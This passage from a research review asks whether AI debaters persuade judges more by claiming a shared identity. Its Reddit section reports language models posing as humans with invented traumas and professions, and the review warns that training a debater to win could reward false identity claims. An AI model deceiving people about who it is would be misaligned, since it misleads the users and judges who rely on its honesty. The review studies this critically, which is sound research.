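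Other experiments broadly support an effect on Republicans, though not consistently. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) tested 387 unvaccinated people who had voted for Donald Trump. Those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say they intended to get it, as opposed to saying they did not. But *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites earlier work in which Trump's endorsement did not change Republicans' intentions.

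An endorsement that appeals to one group can put off another. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports an experiment from October 2020 in which about two-thirds of Americans in the control group intended to get a vaccine once one was available. Trump's endorsement reduced intentions by more than 9 points on average and split them along party lines. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised them by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. When people saw both endorsements, Trump's no longer had a negative or polarising effect.

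A debater who says "as a fellow nurse" to a mixed panel might win over the nurses and irritate the doctors. A debater who knows that the only judge is a nurse doesn't face that risk.

### A scientist who shares the audience's faith

In the experiment most like an identity claim in a debate, the shared identity was religious. For *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. All of them read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines, and read an essay about medical experts who endorsed vaccination. Half of them also read in the biography that Collins was a Christian, heard him declare his trust in Jesus at the start of the video, and read in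 the essay that many medical experts are religious.

The researchers measured the differences on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of the religious material | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Collins shared their values | 14.2 | 12.1 to 16.3 |
| Trust in Collins | 8.42 | 6.11 to 10.72 |
| Willingness to encourage others to vaccinate | 1.69 | 0.27 to 3.11 |
| Intention to vaccinate | 1.45 | 0.16 to 2.73 |

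Learning that Collins was a Christian made people trust him considerably more but barely changed what they planned to do. Both effects were larger among the more religious participants, which fits the laboratory evidence that how strongly a person identifies with a group matters.

Chu and colleagues argue that the other effects came from people's belief that Collins shared their values. Their statistical analysis attributes 3.37 points of increased intention to vaccinate to this belief. That is more than twice the total effect of 1.45 points, so either something else in the religious material discouraged people from vaccinating, or the analysis overstates the role of shared values. It is quite possible that the analysis overstates it, because the researchers randomised the material, not the belief, and people who had already warmed to the vaccine may have been readier to say that Collins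 shared their values.

*Religious beliefs and practices, political orientation, and distrust in healthcare predict attitudes* (2026) notes that very little research has focused on building trust among different religious groups.

### Intentions and behaviour

Pink and Chu's teams measured intentions, which people can state without acting on them. Torres and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking how much participants would pay for masks, in a lottery that gave them a reason to answer honestly. A few days later, they also asked a smaller group about masks, handwashing and distancing, but the self-reported improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

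The Oakland trial measured behaviour directly, since the doctors carried out the tests. It also shows how much people's choices on a screen can differ from what they then do. Among men who had selected a flu shot that came with a payment, about 18% of those with Black doctors and 26% of those with non-Black doctors later declined it. Many gave a medical reason, though they could keep the money either way. These results cover only what happened in the clinic. Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and white men, but this assumes that men with worrying results would get treatment and follow it.

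*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) provides the best evidence on how party endorsements affect behaviour. In October 2021, the researchers spent about $100,000 showing YouTube advertisements of Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine in randomly chosen counties. They estimated that the campaign led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county that saw it. The evidence is weak (one-tailed p = 0.097), but the estimate is based on doses people actually received.

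A debate verdict does not fit neatly into either category. The judge reports a belief moments after reading and undergoes no medical procedure, so the immediate survey answers may be a better guide than the Oakland results. An identity claim could have an effect as large as the one on trust in Collins if judges treat the verdict as a rating of the debaters, but the effect might be closer to the smaller one on intentions if they treat it as a decision. That smaller figure could also be too low for debate, because people who were still unvaccinated in mid-2021 had probably made up their minds, while many judges will start without a view.

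### What a text-only AI could reproduce

The Oakland effect would probably be the hardest for an AI debater to copy. If Alsan and colleagues are right, the men accepted more tests because they could talk more easily with their doctor, in person and about their own health. In a written debate, a language model can adopt a familiar style and answer questions, but it has no face or voice, and the judge may tell it little about herself.

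An impression of shared values is easier to produce. Chu and colleagues added, among other things, a line of biography, and a model could write a similar line about itself for any judge. But Collins's faith was real and publicly known, and participants watched him speak, so the experiment does not show how much effect a written claim from a stranger would have.

Perceived expertise may matter more than group membership. Emily Breza, who worked on both video trials, says in a Harvard Medical School article that physicians have a "trusted messenger" status whatever their race. The trials are consistent with this but do not establish it, because no layperson read the COVID-19 scripts, and doctors also presented the control videos in the summer trial. People may have learned from the information and cared little who delivered it.

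This complicates the nurse example, because "as a fellow nurse" claims expertise in wounds as well as membership of the judge's group, so it might persuade a judge who has never worked on a ward. An experimenter could separate the two by showing the same claim to nurses and to people in other jobs. A larger effect on the nurses would suggest that shared membership adds something, provided that their greater knowledge of wounds did not make them harder to persuade.

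Party endorsements seem to work through a group norm, meaning a belief about what the group does or approves of. In Pink and colleagues' analysis, the effect depended on participants' belief that Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated. In Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans* (2021), James Druckman, one of the researchers, describes respondents as saying they would do what they were told. *Normative influence in a time of distrust and polarization* (2025) reports a survey of Black Americans in which, among the 920 Democrats, those who thought other Democrats approved of vaccination were more likely to intend to get vaccinated. A survey cannot show whether the belief or the intention came first, and people who want a vaccine may assume that their party agrees.

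A text-only AI could invoke a norm by citing an in-group endorsement, such as a nursing association's guidance on dressings. Such an endorsement would be more closely tied to the truth than a false claim to be a nurse. If the association generally gives good advice, the debater defending the right answer will find a genuine endorsement more often, and its opponent will have to quote a minority view or invent an endorsement, which the other side can check.

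## Automated accounts that claimed a human identity on Twitter and Reddit

The doctors in Oakland really were Black and Francis Collins was a Christian, but an AI debater that claims to be a nurse would be inventing its identity. Researchers invented identities for the speakers in several social media experiments. In two, on Twitter, the researchers wrote the messages themselves and posted them from accounts for invented people. In a third, on Reddit, language models wrote the replies, many of which claimed a human background. None of the accounts disclosed what they were, so the results may not carry over to a debater that the judge knows is an AI.

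### Reproaches from white and Black accounts

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) tested whether white men on Twitter would use a racist slur less often after a stranger reproached them, and whether the stranger's race mattered. In August and September 2015 he searched for people who had just tweeted the slur at another user. He kept those he judged to be white men, excluded anyone who seemed to be a minor or to be joking with a friend, and required that at least 3% of a man's recent tweets contain offensive words. This left 242 men.

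Munger randomly chose 51 of them to receive no message. Each of the others received a single tweet from an account he controlled within a day of using the slur. The tweet began "Hey man, just remember that there are real people" and then said that such language hurts them. He called the accounts bots, but they used no language model and the wording never changed.

The accounts differed in apparent race and number of followers. Some had a name and cartoon portrait that suggested a white man, and others had a name and portrait that suggested a Black man. The portraits showed the same face and clothes with different skin colours. Munger bought followers for some accounts to give them 500 to 550 each, while the others had no more than ten. The accounts signalled a racial identity but did not explicitly claim one.

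Only the white accounts with many followers had a reliable effect. In the first week, the men they messaged reduced their use of the slur by 0.26 tweets a day more than the men who received no message. The difference was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months it was indistinguishable from zero. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group tweeted the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the message. The other three kinds of account had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

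Munger randomised the race of the accounts, so he could estimate how it affected people's behaviour outside a laboratory. But his main analysis compares each kind of account with no message at all, not white accounts with Black ones. One kind can have a reliable effect and another an unreliable one even when the difference between them is not reliable. His estimates are also imprecise, because each group had about 50 men. The results suggest that shared race helped when the account also looked popular, but they do not establish how much.

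Missing data could have affected the comparison too. Some men deleted their accounts, made them private or were banned, and Munger assumed that they had stopped using the slur. Of the men who heard from popular white accounts, 18% dropped out before they had tweeted 25 more times, compared with 4% for popular Black accounts, so his assumption favoured the white accounts. But the estimate for the first week barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.25, when he assumed instead that the missing men had kept using the slur as before.

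A debater in a written exchange has no follower count, but it could claim status along with an identity. For example, it might say that it has run a wound clinic for twenty years, not merely that it is a nurse. Munger's results are some reason to expect the fuller claim to work better, although a judge might also doubt it more easily.

### Anonymous users and the risk of a backlash

The reduction appeared only among the 158 men who gave neither their real name nor a picture of themselves. The other 84 did not cut their use of the slur after any kind of message, and those who heard from a Black account with few followers increased their use by 0.28 tweets a day in the first week. Munger had expected the message to work best on men who used their real names or photographs, because he thought they would care more about their standing with other users.

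One explanation is that anonymity makes people think of themselves more as group members and so follow the group's norms more readily, which fits the self-categorization theory that Wyer drew on. This might also apply to debates with anonymous participants, such as those that Michael and colleagues ran. But the men on Twitter chose whether to be anonymous, and Munger warns that those who did may have differed from the others in other ways. He could also be less sure that a man with no name or photograph was white, and so that a white account belonged to the man's in-group.

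Some men reacted angrily. About 30% replied to the message, and the replies were no more hostile to Black accounts than to white ones. Munger suggests this anger may have hidden part of the effect in the first week. He also cites a 2012 study by Harrison and Michelson, in which callers asking for donations to an LGBTQ organisation did worse when they mentioned that they were LGBTQ. Harrison and Michelson think the people they called felt pressured. So an identity claim can reduce support for a speaker, even when it is true and relevant to the request.

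Unlike the judge of a debate, the men in Munger's experiment did not have to decide which of two answers was correct, and they all read the same short appeal, so the results cannot show whether a white account made them think harder about it or simply made them comply. The behavior being measured was also public, whereas a judge usually answers in private. Answering in private weakened the group's influence in the experiment by Abrams and colleagues.

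Munger later sent Democrats and Republicans messages from accounts that shared their political identity, and varied the moral principle in the messages (*Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter*, 2017). Since every account shared the recipient's politics, the experiment does not measure what the shared identity added.

### An endorsed appeal to a shared religion

Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, kept the speaker the same and varied the group that the message invoked. In early 2018 they found 957 Twitter users, most of them in the Gulf states, who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. They replied to these users from a fake account under the name Mohammed Ahmed, who appeared to be from the Gulf.

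There were five versions of the message. One criticised the language without mentioning any shared identity. Two appealed to an identity the user shared with Shia Muslims, either as Arabs or as Muslims. The last two made the same appeals with an endorsement from prominent figures. There was also a control group.

Only the endorsed appeal to a common religion worked. The table shows how the number of anti-Shia tweets changed among users who received each religious message, compared with the control group.

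| Days after the message | Religious appeal alone | Religious appeal with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.95 |
| 2 to 7 | −0.42 | −1.63 |
| 8 to 14 | −0.22 | −2.82 |
| 15 to 30 | 1.38 | −6.41 |

The changes in the right column are all reliable, but none in the middle column is distinguishable from zero. The later figures are larger partly because they cover more days. After the first day, the endorsed message was associated with about 0.3 fewer tweets a day for the rest of the week and about 0.4 fewer a day after that. Unlike the effect in Munger's experiment, this one did not fade within the month. The change is very large given that users had averaged about 10.6 anti-Shia tweets in the month before the message, though a few heavy users account for much of that average. By the last period, Siegel and Badaan could no longer observe 162 of the 957 users. Counting those users as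 having stopped reduced the final estimate to 5.17 tweets.

Here the appeal to the group worked only with an in-group endorsement. The choice of group also mattered, since the endorsed appeal to Arab identity had no reliable effect. Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious leaders influence people by showing them what their community considers acceptable. Party endorsements of vaccination seemed to work the same way.

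The experiment provides only weak evidence on whether it helped that Mohammed Ahmed was from the Gulf. Among users in the Gulf, the endorsed religious message had a reliable effect, reducing anti-Shia tweets by 0.87 on the first day. Among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, the estimated reduction was larger, at 1.34 tweets, but not reliable. Siegel and Badaan acknowledge that this may be due to the smaller sample, which had only 183 users compared with 605 in the Gulf. Even if the message was less effective outside the Gulf, the reason might not be that Mohammed Ahmed was an outsider, since living amid sectarian violence could make people harder to influence, whoever is speaking.

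### Language models on r/ChangeMyView

On Twitter, the researchers used short, fixed messages and decided in advance which identity each would invoke. On Reddit, language models generated long arguments about whatever users had posted and included identity claims that fitted those arguments.

The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's view, even partly, they award its writer a "delta". The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. The poster is therefore a little like a debate judge, but one who starts out disagreeing with everyone who replies.

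From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like ordinary users. They describe the method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that does not give their names. They first discarded posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

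- In the Generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the Personalization condition, they also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another language model had guessed these from the user's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the Community Aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on earlier comments that won deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

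For each post, the models produced 16 candidate replies. A language model then judged them in a knockout tournament, comparing replies in pairs until one had won four rounds. The account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The first two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

A researcher read each reply before it was posted to make sure it contained nothing harmful or unethical, and evidently approved replies that claimed false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The last persona appears to argue against his own group, as some writers did in the experiments by Petty and colleagues.

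The Zurich team reports that no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, but the result suggests that the forum's users did little to expose false claims, although anyone could reply to them. On Twitter, only three of the men in Munger's experiment accused his accounts of being bots. In an AI debate, by contrast, the opponent would have a reason to expose a false claim.

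### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers emailed the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting. In the email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was so important that "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind". The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment.

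The moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April. People objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent, profiled them from their posting histories and invented traumas and professions for the accounts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media, announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team withdrew its paper. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison objected that the replies were unrequested as well as undisclosed.

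The withdrawal matters for the evidence as well as the ethics because the only results are in the extended abstract, which the team wrote while the experiment was still running.

### What the success rates can show

The abstract gives the share of replies in each condition that won a delta, alongside a figure for human users.

| Who wrote the replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
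|---|---|---|
| Models that received the user's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, the AI accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparison is shaky because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI writers. People choose which posts to answer, often reply hastily, and do not usually pick the best of 16 drafts, as the AI accounts did. The researchers did rule out the speed of the AI replies as an explanation for the gap.

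The team also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it had replied to, because users had deleted the rest. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies annoyed them, the remaining posts would make the accounts look more persuasive than they were. Members of the forum later pointed out that some of the users may also have been bots.

The comparisons between the three AI conditions are more trustworthy, since the researchers randomised them, but they provide little evidence about identity claims. Knowing a user's traits would help a model pose as a member of the user's group. Replies written with this knowledge did only about one percentage point better than those written without it, and the intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of several points in either direction. A model that saw only the post could also make an identity claim, and might guess a suitable one. For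 example, if the user mentioned being a teacher, the model could claim to be one too.

More surprisingly, the model trained on the forum's successful comments won deltas only about half as often as the others, even though writing like an established member is a form of identity signal. This is not good evidence that such signals fail, because the training may also have made the model's arguments worse, and the other conditions used three models rather than one.

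### Identity claims in the archived comments

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 archived comments, which came from 33 accounts. The archive may be incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 comments were posted.

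Jaidka and Ahmed looked for two uses of identity. "Adoption" meant a first-person claim to a social, professional or experiential identity, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of abuse. Adoption is close to an identity claim in a debate. "Targeting" meant referring to the identity of the person the comment addressed, such as their age, religion or politics. They also recorded the source of authority each comment appealed to.

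| Feature | Comments | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted an identity | 657 | 42.9% |
| Targeted an identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Did either | 1,030 | 67.2% |
| Appealed to experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Appealed to an outside source, such as a study or law | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Appealed to formal credentials | 59 | 3.9% |

About 22% of the comments did both, which follows from the first three rows. The accounts often claimed to be a certain kind of person (first row) but seldom mentioned a qualification (last row). In one comment, for example, the account said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts do. Nobody could look this up, as with the supposed nurse's experience.

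The figure for targeting probably overstates how often the models addressed users as members of a group. In the examples that Jaidka and Ahmed print, the labels cover any mention of a group, even when the group is only the topic of discussion. One comment counts as targeting because it mentions teenagers who are said to seek out mental health diagnoses, and another because it mentions American tourists and Europeans. Neither mention describes the person who wrote the post. Because targeting is so broad, the 67.2% figure is also a poor measure of how often the models used identity to persuade.

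The figure for experience may have a similar problem. Jaidka and Ahmed define the category as first-person claims based on direct experience, but the printed openings of two of their examples contain none. One explains why schools give detention, and the other compares people aged 25 and 10. First-person experience may come later in the comments.

The language model Llama 3.3 70B applied all these labels, reading one comment at a time. To check the identity labels, Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 comments that the model had marked as containing identity content and 50 that it had not. They found no systematic errors but do not report how many individual labels were wrong. They checked their analysis of cognitive biases much more thoroughly, by having two people assess 400 labels. The 42.9% figure for adoption, which has the clearest definition, is therefore a reasonable estimate but not a precise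 count.

It is also unclear whether people on the forum make such claims less often. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies in which most human comments contained no claim to authority, while almost every AI comment in the archive contained one. But those studies used other comments and did not count adopted identities in the same way. People on r/ChangeMyView may well mention their jobs and backgrounds often, though theirs are usually real. Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison with human comments from the same threads.

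### Why the archive cannot show that the claims worked

The archive does not record which condition or model produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not check whether models that knew a user's traits claimed to share them more often. Their counts also combine identities that matched the user's own with those that did not. An account posing as a trauma counsellor, for example, is an in-group speaker to another counsellor but an outsider with relevant expertise to most users.

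Matching each comment to the deltas it won would not settle the matter either. Identity claims may be more common in discussions of personal subjects, such as abuse or parenting, where people could be more or less willing to change their minds for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the claim, an experimenter would have to post the same reply with and without it, much as Munger kept his message the same and changed the name and portrait. Doing this with people who have agreed to take part would avoid the Zurich team's ethical failings, but participants may read differently when they know they are in an experiment.

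The archive shows that language models often claimed false identities when researchers selected their replies in a contest. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the researchers told at least some of the models to disregard ethical considerations, so a model with ordinary instructions might make such claims less often.

The tournament could also have made identity claims common in posted comments even if they were rare in drafts. If only one candidate reply in 20 claimed an identity, independently of the others, a batch of 16 would still contain at least one such reply 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If the judging model always chose one when available, more than half of the posted comments would claim an identity. It is not known whether the model preferred these replies, because the archive contains only posted comments, not the 15 candidates that lost each time. The models may instead have made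 such claims in nearly half of their drafts. Training a debater to win could make identity claims even more common, because it repeats the selection many times.

The contest also gave the models no reason to claim an identity only when their answers were correct, because the forum's rules required the accounts to argue against whatever opinion a user had posted, whether or not it was sound.

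## Language models that write or behave like the person they address

The Reddit experiment left open whether a language model gains anything by posing as someone like the reader. Other experiments have compared models that resemble their audience with models that don't. In one, readers had to guess who had written the text. Several others are closer to AI debate because people knew they were talking to a machine, but most of these measured how people felt about the machine, not what they came to believe.

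### GPT-4 as a fellow partisan

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 is more persuasive when it writes like a member of the reader's political party. They recruited 4,955 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They chose three statements that divide the parties: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. A control group read no messages. Every other participant read one short message about each statement, written by GPT-4 or a professional political consultant. The messages a participant read either all supported the statements or all opposed them.

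For the ordinary messages, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a persuasive argument. For the role-play messages, they told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to pick arguments that such a person would find persuasive. Whether a role-play message imitated the reader's own party or the other one was random. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to reveal which party it was imitating, so its messages could contain identity signals but not an identity claim.

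The researchers also told GPT-4 to pass as human, with or without role-play, and told readers nothing about the author in advance. After reading, participants chose the most likely author from eight options. A little over 22% picked an AI language model, as did 25% of those who had read only the consultants' messages, so readers evidently could not tell GPT-4's messages from the consultants'.

GPT-4 was no more persuasive overall when it wrote as a member of the reader's own party. On a 100-point scale, these messages moved opinions 1.23 points further than ordinary messages when they argued for the statements and 1.28 points less when they argued against them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they average out to about zero. The reported p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for that average of roughly −1.5 to 1.5 points, so the experiment could have missed an advantage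 of about one point.

Matched role-play beat mismatched role-play on two of the six positions, by 4.26 points for the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.69 for opposition to vaccine mandates. On vaccine mandates, however, matched messages did no better than ordinary ones, so the gap seems to come from the other party's voice putting readers off rather than their own party's voice persuading them. Pink and colleagues found the reverse with vaccine endorsements, but those came from real politicians whose party everyone knew.

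GPT-4's party signals may have been too faint. Participants correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time, and a reader who doesn't recognise the writer as a fellow Republican has no reason to respond to them as one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may get partisans' beliefs wrong, or may reduce a varied group to an off-putting stereotype. They also note that explicit party cues were persuasive in earlier research, so a propagandist who used them might do better. A debater who writes "as a fellow nurse" also names the shared group explicitly.

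Even GPT-4's ordinary messages were more persuasive than the consultants', by 3.01 points when arguing for the statements and 2.35 when arguing against. This lead came from right-leaning positions, while GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive on left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats, who may be worse at arguing for views they reject.

### Fitting the argument to the reader

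A much larger project measured how much knowing about the person it is addressing helps a model persuade them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, most of which were trying to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared their opinions with a control group's, again on a 100-point scale.

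The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they added the person's initial rating of the issue, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. They also trained models on earlier conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party. In the third, they trained a "reward model" to predict which of several draft replies would most persuade that person, and sent that reply. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it, a gain of about 5%. No single method added more than one point.

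Other changes to the models usually mattered more.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, with open-source models | 2.32 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
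| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |

These figures come from different comparisons, so small differences between them mean little. For commercial models, choosing replies with a reward model added hardly more than personalization did. But a developer's training of a model before release can matter a lot. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated size, released months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

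The reward model picked from at least 12 drafts at each turn, much as a tournament picked the Reddit replies, in which the model often claimed an identity. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute the gains in their experiments mainly to the models' use of information. They also found that the changes that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. A debater trained to win might therefore learn to make many dubious claims before it learned to claim a false identity, such as being a nurse.

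The 0.43 points don't show that an identity claim would also do little, because personalizing an argument changes the message but not the speaker. A debater that knows the judge is a nurse might skip the basics of infection and discuss how each dressing schedule would work on a busy ward. An AI that is open about being an AI can do this honestly, and its opponent can answer the points it makes. Adding "as a fellow nurse" changes only who seems to be giving the reasons.

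In the role-play experiment, GPT-4 both adopted a partisan's voice and chose arguments to suit partisans. If the experiment had found a clear advantage, nobody could have told whether the voice or the arguments caused it. Separating their effects would take four versions of the same case, with and without tailored arguments, each with and without the claim to be a nurse.

### Chatbots with a matching personality

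In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) asked whether people feel closer to a chatbot that talks like them, even when they know it is a chatbot. They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Every participant chatted with two versions of a model, called Pat and Alex, and then rated six statements about each, such as "I felt that we are similar" and "I would chat with them again". The person's "affiliation" with each version was the average of these ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2.

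In the first experiment, one version of GPT-4 mimicked an anxious person and the other a person without anxiety. In the second, one mimicked an extrovert and the other an introvert. After excluding people who had barely engaged or whose chats were unusually short or long, the researchers analysed 89 participants in the first experiment and 97 in the second. They checked whether participants with more of a trait felt closer to each version.

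| Version of the chatbot | Participant's trait | Correlation with affiliation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Anxiety | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| Not anxious | Anxiety | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| Extroverted | Extroversion | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Introverted | Extroversion | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Neither the second nor the fourth correlation was clearly negative. Both would have been if people simply felt closer to chatbots like themselves, because calm people would have favoured the calm version and introverts the introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are harder to convey in a short written chat than worry or high spirits.

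Even the positive results only compare participants with each other. They show that anxious people liked the anxious chatbot more than calm people did, but not that anxious people preferred it to the calm chatbot. Participants as a whole much preferred the calm one, giving it 0.61 on average and the anxious one about −0.2. An anxious judge could respond to an anxious debater more warmly than other judges would and still prefer a calm opponent.

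The preregistered third experiment dealt with this by measuring each person's personality first. The researchers then instructed GPT-4.1 to mirror that person's scores on five broad traits in one conversation and reverse them in the other. The analysis included all 100 participants, and 64% felt closer to the model when it mirrored them. The average difference was 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

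Participants may have preferred the mirror version because it was more pleasant, rather than because it resembled them. People who score high on agreeableness get an agreeable mirror and a disagreeable opposite, and almost anyone might prefer the agreeable one. The mirror versions wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and agreeable participants preferred the mirror most strongly. No trait predicted a preference for the opposite version. A fairer test would compare two equally pleasant chatbots, only one of which resembled the participant.

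Participants responded socially to the AI even though they knew it was an AI. But in the first two experiments, and apparently in the third, the researchers had told them that the aim was to see whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. This invites people to set aside the fact that it isn't one. A debate judge who has just learned that both debaters are language models isn't invited to do that.

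A larger experiment found much less benefit from a shared personality. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Bytes of a Feather*, had 1,000 people in the UK talk for three to five minutes with an extroverted or introverted version of GPT-5 about a topic such as taxes on the rich or the value of space exploration. Participants again knew they were talking to an AI. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted version equally. Introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did, and rated it as less competent and less warm. Sharing a personality with the chatbot did not reliably affect how far people's opinions moved.

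The introverts also saw the introverted chatbot as less like themselves than extroverts did, even though it had been given their trait. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a hesitant partner. Personality may also be a poor stand-in for group membership, because few people think of introverts as a group with a shared view on something like taxes, whereas a nurse reading about wounds may think of herself as a member of her profession.

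### A chatbot with the user's own problem

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an openly identified AI making an identity claim. Its chatbots claimed to have been through what the user was going through. Participants in the United States knew they would be discussing personal concerns with a chatbot, and they talked about worries from their real careers.

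The method used GPT-4o throughout. In a short opening conversation, the model asked about the user's main concern and circumstances. After every two turns, it checked whether the conversation had revealed at least three relevant details about the user, such as their job, goals or values. It then wrote five fictional characters who shared the concern but differed in other details, each with a background and a story of overcoming a similar problem. The user chose one, and the chatbot played that character in the main conversation.

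In the researchers' worked example, the user is a 27-year-old computer science graduate who is interested in AI research and feels left behind by friends with settled careers. The invented character is a 26-year-old computer science graduate who could not get a research job, taught himself by replicating published papers, blogged about it and eventually joined a start-up. In one of the real conversations, a chatbot said that it had made itself more visible to senior managers and won a promotion, although it had never held a job and the user had every reason to know that.

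Oh and colleagues randomly assigned 210 people to this chatbot or to one of two others that had no character. Only one of those two made brief, general remarks about itself, such as that it admired cardiology because of the heart's intricate systems. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or strayed off topic, 170 remained. These are some of their average ratings on seven-point scales.

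| Rating | Character sharing the user's concern | General remarks about itself | No character |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very relevant to me" | 5.75 | 4.24 | 4.19 |
| Feeling a bond with the chatbot | 4.26 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Engagement | 5.56 | 4.92 | 4.57 |
| Wanting to continue in future | 4.82 | 4.03 | 4.15 |

Ratings on five of the six questions about rapport rose reliably from the chatbot with no character, to the one that made general remarks, to the one with the shared concern. Of the seven questions about the experience of using the chatbot, only the one about engagement showed a reliable rise after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. General remarks did little by themselves, so the benefit seems to depend on the story fitting the user.

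Only participants who got the tailored character could choose theirs, from a list of five. Having a choice may have made the chatbot seem more relevant and so inflated its ratings, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. The invented story also gave the chatbot specific advice to offer, which people could have valued from any source. Isolating the effect of the identity claim would require comparing a chatbot that says "I replicated published papers and it got me a job" with one that says "Some graduates replicate published papers and it gets them jobs".

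The conversations give mixed evidence of how close people felt. A language model scored how much each message revealed about its writer. Users seem to have reciprocated the tailored chatbot's disclosures. They shared something personal 62% of the time when it had just done so, compared with 25% after its other messages. With the chatbot that made general remarks, the figures were 43% and 45%. Yet users revealed less on average to the tailored chatbot (0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3) than to the one that made general remarks (1.11) or the one with no character (0.90).

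Still, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot did not reject it for having an invented past, which suggests that disclosing that a debater is an AI may not be enough to make its identity claims useless. A debater could use the same technique if the judge asks it questions, since GPT-4o often needed only two to six turns to learn enough to build a character. But these conversations had no opponent to dispute the story. Oh and colleagues warn that people could trust such characters too much if they used them for medical advice or mental health support.

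### Liking a chatbot and being persuaded by it

A judge can come to like a debater without moving towards its answer. Castiello's team and Oh's team measured affiliation, rapport and enjoyment, but not whether the chatbot had changed anyone's mind. The role-play and personalization experiments measured opinions. Eder and colleagues measured both liking and opinions in the same people, and the results for the two differed.

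They gave the chatbot an opinion as well as a personality. It argued for or against a proposition, such as that the rich should pay more tax, and participants recorded their own views before and after the conversation. The coefficients below show how each outcome varied with a participant's initial support for the proposition. A positive number in the middle column, or a negative one in the right column, means the outcome was higher when the chatbot agreed with the participant.

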